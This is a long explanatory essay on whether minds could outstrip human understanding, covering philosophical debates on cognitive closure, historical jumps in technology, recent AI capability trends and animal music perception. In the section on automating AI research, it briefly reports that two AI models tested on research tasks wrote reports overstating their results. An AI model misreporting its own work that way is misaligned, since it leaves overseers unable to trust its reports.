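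The history of mathematics gives him some support. The ancient Greeks asked how to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and a straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel used algebra that the Greeks didn't have to prove that it can't be done. The Greeks could ask the question more than two thousand years before anyone had the concepts to answer it.

McGinn's paper contains a possible answer to Dennett. He imagines a mind that can form only ideas copied from what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, but it might notice things that atoms explain, such as sugar disappearing in water, and remain puzzled forever. This makes permanent bafflement conceivable, but it isn't the clear case Dennett asked for, because the mind is imaginary. McGinn also mentions five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but they may come to understand it as they grow up.

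Dennett's reply is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares a particular question a permanent mystery. It applies to missing concepts only when people can already ask the question, so it doesn't affect Wolpert's paramecium. An investigation can also end with a theory that works but still baffles everyone. As for missing experiences, biologists have learned a great deal about sonar by asking questions, but they haven't learned what it is like to be a bat.

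### Tools and groups

Boudry and colleagues think that philosophers who believe in cognitive closure are wrong to measure what a single brain can do without help. Writing extends human memory, and mathematics and computers let climate scientists model a system that nobody could model in their head. Working together helps too, since the scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson even though probably no single scientist does.

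In one thought experiment, extraterrestrial anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They report that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics, because humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds. The report would have been wrong, even though the human brain has hardly changed since then. This is strong evidence against the simple argument that evolution can't have equipped us for deep science. But people can list only the successes, because nobody would know to count a truth that had remained unthinkable for all 40,000 years as a failure.

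Tools and training can also help with missing insights. Newton made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. The solar system once seemed a bizarre idea, but physicists later used it as a model of the atom. That model was wrong, but it helped students move toward a better one. Experienced quantum physicists can often sense that a result is wrong before they do the calculation. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to make each step harder rather than stop progress abruptly. They accept that even experts may never fully grasp quantum mechanics intuitively, and that some future theory may be too difficult for anybody.

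Boudry and colleagues don't explain how far this idea of a tool extends. A tool adds to people's understanding only if they can follow at least part of what it gives them. Without that condition, if a superintelligence counts as a tool, people could claim to understand everything it understood because they owned it. That would be no more convincing than an ant's claim to understand disease because a human worked for it.

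Tools help least with experiences that humans lack. Boudry and colleagues say that scientific instruments translate physical phenomena into a form human senses can detect. A bat detector, for example, turns ultrasound into clicks or chirps that people can hear. The listener learns when a bat is nearby and perhaps which species it is, but still hears as a human does.

Boudry and colleagues argue that McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented, could bring us closer to explaining consciousness. They doubt that he could know this without knowing more about consciousness than his theory allows. This is a serious problem for his specific claim, but less of a problem for someone who thinks only that something is probably beyond us. Boudry and colleagues themselves say it would be hubris to assume that nothing is.

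### Davidson's argument from translation

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a way of organising experience. He connects schemes with languages: people who can translate each other's languages share a scheme. A completely different scheme would then belong to speakers whose language we couldn't translate at all. But we recognise sounds as speech by working out what the speakers mean and believe. If we couldn't interpret any of the sounds, we would have no grounds for calling them a language.

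Davidson realised that this was too quick, because it comes close to defining a language as something we can translate. He therefore asked what it could mean for an untranslatable scheme to fit the world, and answered that its sentences would have to be largely true. But our idea of truth in another language depends on translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and we can't state that condition without translating the sentence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

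The argument applies to missing concepts. It doesn't apply to missing insights, because people can state a theory in their own language even if it baffles them, or to missing experiences, because "bats have experiences that we can't imagine" is an ordinary English sentence.

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. If one of these people suggested that there were truths nobody could ever understand, the suggestion would be correct, because general relativity would be one of them. Yet Davidson's argument would lead these people to dismiss the suggestion as meaningless. Nagel's reply is good because it separates what people can judge from what is true.

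A superintelligence would also be unlikely to think in a way that we couldn't translate at all. Today's language models learn from human writing, and a more capable successor could probably discuss most subjects with us. Davidson thought that even a partial failure of translation could not establish a difference in concepts. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things, and that we can always treat any remaining differences as differences of opinion. That seems too strong when one side can teach the other. An adult who fails to explain relativity to a five-year-old would conclude that the child lacks the necessary concepts, not that the child disagrees.

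People might have grounds for recognising a language they couldn't read. Suppose one machine inspects a bridge and sends another a string of symbols. The second machine, which has never seen the bridge, then repairs exactly the right fault, and this happens hundreds of times. The strings evidently carry information about bridges. Davidson could say that anyone who knows this much has begun to translate the strings, but that person might never get any further. Even then, the machines need not know anything about bridges that people can't discover. Human engineers might have found the same fault using a theory of their own. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, points out that even if alien scientists represented the world in ways we can't understand, it wouldn't follow that any part of the world is closed to us.

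## What past technologies and AI trends show about jumps

Nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the gradual progress that Christiano sees in the history of technology, and AI Impacts went looking for others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports what its researchers found in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. Ten events produced jumps that were both large (at least a century of earlier progress) and robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend:

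| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
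| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
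| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A big jump on a chart may have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of about one mile, but it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 transatlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But penicillin, which was much less unpleasant to take than the previous syphilis drug, was hardly more effective and caused no jump in the syphilis figures that AI Impacts examined.

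Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or roughly 1% per decade. These jumps were rare but big enough to account for 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers mostly chose trends that somebody already suspected of jumping.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read about each. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't, and he rated 12 of the jumps as big. He guessed that about a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. He rounded this to 10% and estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any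 given year, which gives 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

That matches AI Impacts' annual rate, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Sempere relied mainly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump from 10% to about 30%, and said he hadn't derived the number in a principled way.

The annual rate may also be the wrong figure to apply to AI, because it comes from fields that often took decades or centuries to make much progress. If AI changes as much in ten years as shipbuilding did in three hundred, the annual rate will understate the chance of a jump, and the 14% share of progress will be a better guide.

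### How steady progress turns into a jump

Explosives show how much the choice of curve can matter. Over about a thousand years, people raised the power of explosives from roughly 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled twice in a thousand years, or once every 500 years, and the leap from 2 to 4,500 was worth

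log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) × 500 ≈ 5,600 years.

If the earlier progress was linear, power rose by 0.0015 a year, and the same leap was worth

(4,500 − 2) ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 3,000,000 years.

These calculations use rounded figures, and AI Impacts' own estimate is the 7,000 years in the table. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump by any of these estimates, but the size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The ship was about 400 years early against an exponential curve. However, the size of British warships had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

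Grace suggests several possible explanations for the nuclear jump. Nuclear weapons use a new source of energy, which holds far more energy per kilogram than any chemical. By the time physicists understood that these weapons were possible, it was already well worth building them on a huge scale. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI companies have been spending heavily for years, so a sudden increase in spending is less likely to cause a jump in AI.

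A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, and other kinds of thresholds produced several of the jumps in the table. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing is at least 1,600 miles. Planes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when they finally had the range. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record reflected 16 years of steady improvement all at once.

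Intercontinental missiles jumped for a similar reason. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must build up extreme speed early to reach another continent. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots, and the fastest plane in the record had reached 288. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump. So a jump in one measure may still be predictable from progress in another.

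Jumps were most common in measures that capture only one feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These measures averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, against 0.7 for the others. None of the six trends that measured a product's overall performance had a jump of a century or more. Six is a small sample, but this suggests that AI is more likely to jump on a narrow test than in general usefulness. Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped. Chess programs improved smoothly, and their most striking result came only four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

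Sharp changes in the rate of progress were about as common as jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one such change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace made this count quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it. If the count holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and that progress might add more than the jump itself.

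### Emergent abilities

The best-known claim of jumps in AI comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 collected tasks that small language models couldn't do and larger ones could. On three-digit addition, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then began to get the sums right. They called such abilities emergent and held that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

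In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness came mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves by 19 percentage points on each step, but someone who checks only final answers sees it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden improvements became gradual.

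This explains the jump, but the jump still matters. An assistant that books a ten-part journey correctly 11% of the time is useless, while one that does it 90% of the time might be worth paying for. As with the early planes, steady progress on one measure suddenly changes what people can do with the technology.

All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even on measures that gave partial credit.

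Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar claim about much larger models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). At a loss of about 0.99, OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation, and at about 0.91 they could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, they acquired transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. He expects more new ones between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. So even if the loss falls smoothly, the next model's abilities could still surprise everyone.

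### Scores on broad tests

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress. One measure was Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Grace found the same combination of a jump and faster progress in older technologies.

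The jump was small by AI Impacts' standards. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 133 in the autumn of 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 a couple of months later. If the best models had been gaining about 7 points a year, the 9.5-point gain put o1 roughly a year ahead of the trend.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training models for. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

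In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the extra 5 points equalled about four months of progress, even before subtracting the time between the two models. That gain is not a jump, and on its own it is not a change of rate. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

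At this pace, a ten-year jump would be a gain of 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI Impacts' ten-year minimum works well for bridges and explosives, but it may be too strict for AI. A company that suddenly got three years ahead of its competitors would fall short of it, but might still have an enormous advantage.

The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to ordinary work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, against about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If models took about a year to get from 2.5% to 21%, the further 20 points equal about a year of progress on a linear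 trend, or four months on an exponential one. Among the broad tests, this result is the closest to a jump, but the trend is only a year old. Scores also can't go above 100%, so at this pace the index could never show a jump of ten years.

METR's best-known chart shows the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human programmer. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the record from two months earlier and about three months ahead of the trend. But METR's margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. A result of 5 hours would have been no improvement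 on the earlier record, while 66 hours would have been about 16 months ahead of the trend.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, describes a similar case from May 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours on METR's chart and some people on Twitter panicked. The model was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for language models, adds that METR's chart covers only software and is based on a 50% success rate. Better tests might settle how fast such abilities are growing, but they are hard to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

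### A break in pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss figures show a much sharper change than any of these tests. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits put the speedup at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

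OpenAI's o3 model had a loss of 0.902, and the model that began to solve major mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. At the old rate, a fall of that size would have taken more than six years. OpenAI achieved most of it in 2026, but over a series of models, so this was a change of rate rather than a single jump.

The acceleration may have a fairly ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, progress had been unusually slow before, and the faster rate is partly catch-up, which can't go on indefinitely. OpenAI also attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and a smaller part to help from AI. The break is therefore weak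 evidence that the feedback behind an intelligence explosion has started, although Pachocki says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Part of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measures loss. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a worry that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into pieces. GPT-4o and later models use a newer method. If its pieces are longer, each one is harder to guess, and a newer model would score worse even if it predicted the whole text equally well. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look steeper. Thezvi doubts that this explains the shape of the graph.

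It is harder to explain why the broad tests show no matching break. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's own version of it changed pace when the loss did, as METR's researchers pointed out on December 5. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of writing to work through a problem, which raises test scores without improving the underlying predictions. Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, support this. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives them for four OpenAI models:

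| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress that the loss figures don't show. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3.

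*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but Techkoll notes that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI had caused a sudden acceleration across the industry, the two companies' curves would probably look more alike.

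The timing of the changes on Epoch's index supports the same conclusion. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the scores by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, and each company has sped up only once. METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic and credited it largely to AI's help with research. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether it was instead the same speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

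This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, but it doesn't refute it, because METR had evidence from inside the company that nostalgebraist lacks. If the pace doubled a third time at a company that had already changed to reasoning models, that would be much harder to explain without AI's help.

### Mathematics and AI research

AI's progress in 2026 looked most sudden in mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof by an internal Anthropic model that overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. On November 23, Anthropic and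 OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. In early December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

The number of famous problems solved by AI rose from roughly zero to at least five in three months. AI Impacts wouldn't call this a jump, because it doesn't count rises from zero. The rise looks more like the case of the planes that suddenly beat the liners. Models had been getting better at mathematics quickly since 2024, but a model slightly too weak to solve a famous problem adds nothing to the count. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when the one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results. Thezvi objects that this doesn't show the lower loss caused those results, since many other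 things were improving at the same time.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also suggest that several developers were approaching the same threshold together. If one company had made a huge leap, it would be odd for a rival to match its result on the same day. The effect on mathematicians was still sudden, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a slightly better system can have very different effects, at least within one field.

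Pachocki thinks that research on pretraining could go the same way as soon as 2027. He points out that the field has a long history of simple ideas that everybody missed for years, but admits that pretraining research depends on experiments more than mathematics does.

Epoch tested something close to this in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results aren't comparable.

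Four results on a new test are too few to establish a trend, so they don't show a jump or a change of rate. They are good evidence that those two models couldn't replace a strong AI researcher, but much weaker evidence about the next few models, because OpenAI's models also went more than a year without solving the open problems the company gave them.

### What outsiders can see

Delayed releases can make steady progress look sudden. If the score of a company's best internal model rises 14 points a year, and the company releases each model a year after training it, the public sees the same steady rise one year late. If the company then releases its newest model immediately, the best public score rises by a year's worth of progress in a day, even though progress inside the company hasn't sped up. The apparent jump can't exceed the progress made during the delay, so delayed releases could explain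 a jump of one year's progress but hardly one of ten years'.

Claude Mythos may be a similar case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one step up at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's report added several internal models to the chart, and these continue upwards on a steeper line, so the apparent jump now looks more like the start of faster progress.

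But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the points also fit both a jump at Mythos and faster progress afterward, at 1.63 times the earlier pace compared with METR's 1.9. There are too few points to choose between the two fits with much confidence, and only Anthropic has the rest of the data.

Secrecy could also hide a real jump. A company that suddenly got two years ahead might keep its best model for its own research and release weaker ones every few months, each a little better than the last. The public scores would then follow an ordinary trend.

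## What the gap between animals and humans shows

The evolutionary record is much longer than the technological one. Slugs and people descend from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago, so biologists can check the slug analogy's assumptions about the gap between them. They can also ask whether the last part of human evolution, from apes to humans, happened suddenly.

### What a slug has to work with

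The sea slug *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 neurons, some of them a millimetre across, according to Zhao, Wang and Martin (2009), in *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures*. Nautilus' *What sea slugs taught us about our brain* compares this with the traditional figure of 100 billion for humans. A more careful count gives 86 billion, about 4.3 million times as many as *Aplysia* has. Land slugs have more neurons than *Aplysia*. In *Limax*, the higher smell centre alone contains more than 100,000, as Matsuo, Yamanaka and Matsuo (2018) report in *RFamidergic neurons in the olfactory centers of the terrestrial slug Limax*.

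Researchers may still be undercounting neurons. For *Functional mapping of the molluscan brain guided by synchrotron X-ray tomography* (2025), Crossley, Simon and colleagues scanned a pond snail's brain and found 1,099 neurons in the two clusters that control feeding, more than three times an earlier estimate. Almost half were inside the clusters, where few people had looked. A threefold error hardly matters when two brains differ by a factor of millions, but it is about as large as the whole difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's.

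Slugs learn surprisingly well. In *One-trial associative learning modifies food odor preferences of a terrestrial mollusc* (1981), Sahley, Gelperin and Rudy exposed *Limax* slugs once to the smell of potato or carrot together with a very bitter liquid. The slugs then lost much of their liking for that smell, but not for other food smells. *Complex computation in a small neural network* (1985) reports that slugs that had eaten a diet lacking an amino acid still remembered the lesson 127 days later.

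In *An analysis of associative learning in a terrestrial mollusc*, Sahley, Rudy and Gelperin also found blocking, an effect psychologists knew from vertebrates. Suppose a slug has learned that the smell of carrot predicts a bitter taste, and then smells carrot and potato together before the same taste. It learns little about the potato smell, because the carrot smell already predicted the bitterness. So even a slug does more than link things that happen at the same time.

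Slugs and snails have no ears, which is the bigger problem. They do have statocysts, fluid-filled spheres lined with between 10 and 3,000 hair cells. A tiny stone or a mass of crystals inside shifts when the animal tilts, allowing it to sense which way is down. *Marine invertebrates and noise* (2023) defines hearing broadly enough to include any response to vibrations from a source that isn't touching the animal. Even so, its list of sensitivity studies includes no slugs or snails, and the only molluscs in it are bivalves, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

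A slug might still sense something of the piano. Biologists used to think that only vertebrates and some arthropods could hear, until a laboratory in Michigan found that the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, responds to sound in the air. National Geographic's *These worms hear with their whole bodies* explains that the worm's skin works as an eardrum. Wang, Ronan and colleagues suggest in *Characterization of auditory sensation in C. elegans* that hearing may have evolved more widely than people assumed. A slug on the stage could also feel the low notes through the floor.

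If a device released one smell for high notes and another for low ones, the slug *Limax* could probably be taught to approach a piccolo and avoid a tuba, given what it can learn. It would still be very far from appreciating Mozart, but part of the gap between the slug and a human listener comes from its lack of hearing rather than its lack of intellect.

### What other animals do with music

Animals with ears get further with music. In 1984 Debra Porter and Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons with food for pecking one disc during Bach's organ music and another during Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*. The birds learned the task, and *Music Perception in a Comparative Context* notes that they didn't seem to depend on a particular sequence of notes. According to *Reality Check*, a message to a mailing list on hearing research, they immediately applied the distinction to other composers, for example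 grouping Buxtehude and Scarlatti with Bach, and Elliott Carter and Walter Piston with Stravinsky.

Shigeru Watanabe and Katsufumi Sato (1999) did something similar with seven Java sparrows, using Bach and Schoenberg. They dropped two birds that failed to reach 80% correct within 60 sessions. Four of the remaining five could then tell apart new pieces by the same composers, and all five could tell Vivaldi from Carter. Okaichi and Okaichi (2001), in *Music discrimination by rats*, taught eight rats to tell Mozart from either the Beatles' "Yesterday" or white noise. The rats trained with "Yesterday" took twice as long to learn as those trained with white noise.

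It is hard to tell what the animals are listening to. Animals that seemed to recognise tunes in a 1982 experiment had apparently relied on the pitch of the opening notes. Ava Chase guarded against this in her 2001 study of koi carp. Improbable Research's *Music discriminations by carp (Cyprinus carpio)* (2017) quotes her result for a fish called Oro, which could tell two melodies apart without any clue from the sound of the instrument, even after she removed the first note or clipped both ends of the melodies. A second fish, Beauty, inexplicably got worse and had to leave the study. Oro's result doesn't show that carp in general can do this.

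An animal that can tell two pieces of music apart may not prefer either one. Live Science's *Do Goldfish Prefer Bach or Stravinsky?* describes goldfish that had learned to distinguish the two composers. When researchers played Bach at one end of a tank and Stravinsky at the other, the fish showed no preference. Java sparrows may be different. In an earlier experiment by Watanabe and a colleague, two of four birds spent more time on a perch that played Bach than on one that played Schoenberg.

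Tamarins and marmosets mostly prefer silence to music. McDermott and Hauser (2007), in *Nonhuman primates prefer slow tempos but dislike music overall*, put these monkeys in an apparatus with two chambers, each of which played something different when the animal entered. *Monkeys prefer silence* (2007) reports that they spent about two-thirds of their time with a flute lullaby at 65 beats a minute rather than with techno at 369. But when silence was an option, they avoided lullabies and a Mozart concerto. Eight humans in a similar test preferred music. BioEd Online reports that tamarins also showed no preference for consonant sounds over dissonant ones.

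This might only mean that the music was unsuited to monkeys. Tenenbaum (2009) reports that the psychologist Charles Snowdon and the musician David Teie played tamarins 30-second pieces that Teie had based on the monkeys' own calls. The monkeys, which had ignored human music, responded appropriately to pieces modelled on threatening calls and on friendly ones. In *Playing music to animals*, Kriengwatana and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent research and found that it often neglects crucial facts about the music, the listener and the setting. A lack of interest in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence about a species.

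Newer research on rhythm has narrowed the gap. In 2009 Aniruddh Patel and colleagues showed that a cockatoo called Snowball moved in time with a pop song and adjusted when they changed its speed. In 2022 Japanese researchers reported that rats make small head movements in time with a Mozart sonata. Macaques in Mexico that had learned to tap along with a metronome could then tap along with real songs. The best performer is Ronan, a sea lion in California, who kept a beat more consistently than ten students in a 2025 study by Peter Cook and colleagues.

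None of this shows that an animal understands music as a listener at a concert does. Part of that understanding is hearing how notes relate to one another. If you play "Happy Birthday" starting on a higher note, every pitch changes, but people still recognise it at once because the steps between the notes are the same. Most animals that researchers have tested find this hard or impossible, and recognise a tune mainly by its exact pitches. There are partial exceptions, including rhesus monkeys that still recognised simple tunes after researchers shifted the tunes by a whole octave.

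So hearing music, telling pieces apart, preferring some of them and understanding them are separate abilities. The slug can't hear, so it has none of them. The goldfish hears the concerto and can learn to tell it from Stravinsky, but has no preference between them. If a greater mind made music from sounds humans can hear, humans would more likely resemble the goldfish than the slug.

### Whether the step from ape to human was a jump

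Yudkowsky cites the rise of humans over apes as evidence that returns to intelligence don't diminish sharply. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a small change in brains made that much difference, a small change in an AI might too.

The brains themselves look like a case of more of the same. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of counting neurons that involves dissolving a brain into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. She and her colleagues concluded that a human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size:

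| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimate) | 28 billion | 6 billion |

Herculano-Houzel thinks the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, explains much of our advantage over other animals. Elephants fit this explanation because most of their neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Pilot whales fit it less well, since another team estimated that they have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as we do.

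Nor did the growth come all at once. Our ancestors' brains went from about 450 cubic centimetres to 1,350 over roughly three million years. With 25 years to a generation, that is 120,000 generations and an average gain of

(1,350 − 450) ÷ 120,000 = 0.0075 cubic centimetres per generation,

which is less than a drop of water. Thomas Püschel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that brains had grown gradually within each human species, rather than leaping from one species to the next. The gap looks abrupt today partly because every species in between is extinct. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, people might find it much harder to say where apes stop and humans start.

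Gradual change can still lead to a break in kind, and the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli think it did in human evolution. *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) disputes Darwin's claim that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind". In it, they argued that animals notice resemblances they can perceive, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, we can see that a king is to a kingdom as a captain is to a ship, although a king doesn't look like a captain.

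In one common test, an animal sees two identical shapes, such as two circles, and must choose between a pair of squares and a triangle paired with a star. The squares are correct because they are also identical to each other. Some chimpanzees and baboons have passed such tests. Penn and his colleagues replied that an animal can pass by noticing how much variety each picture contains, since two circles and two squares both have none. Pigeons and baboons had done well with pictures of sixteen items, where the difference in variety is large, and worse with pictures of only a few.

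Some of their critics offered better evidence from dolphins, parrots and other animals. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed the test with pairs after learning only to match single pictures that were alike. The objection about variety applies to this result too, so it doesn't settle the matter. Other critics accepted that the difference was large but thought language had produced much of it. Chimpanzees do better on these tests after training with plastic tokens that stand for "same" and "different", and young children do better when they have words for the relations.

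Penn and his colleagues denied that language alone could explain the gap. They pointed to people who had lost most of their language through brain damage and could still reason about causes. But those people had already spent decades thinking with the help of language. The token-trained chimpanzees are better evidence. Nobody has trained a chimpanzee to do algebra, but the token training suggests that some of what looks like a fixed limit on a mind is a lack of tools.

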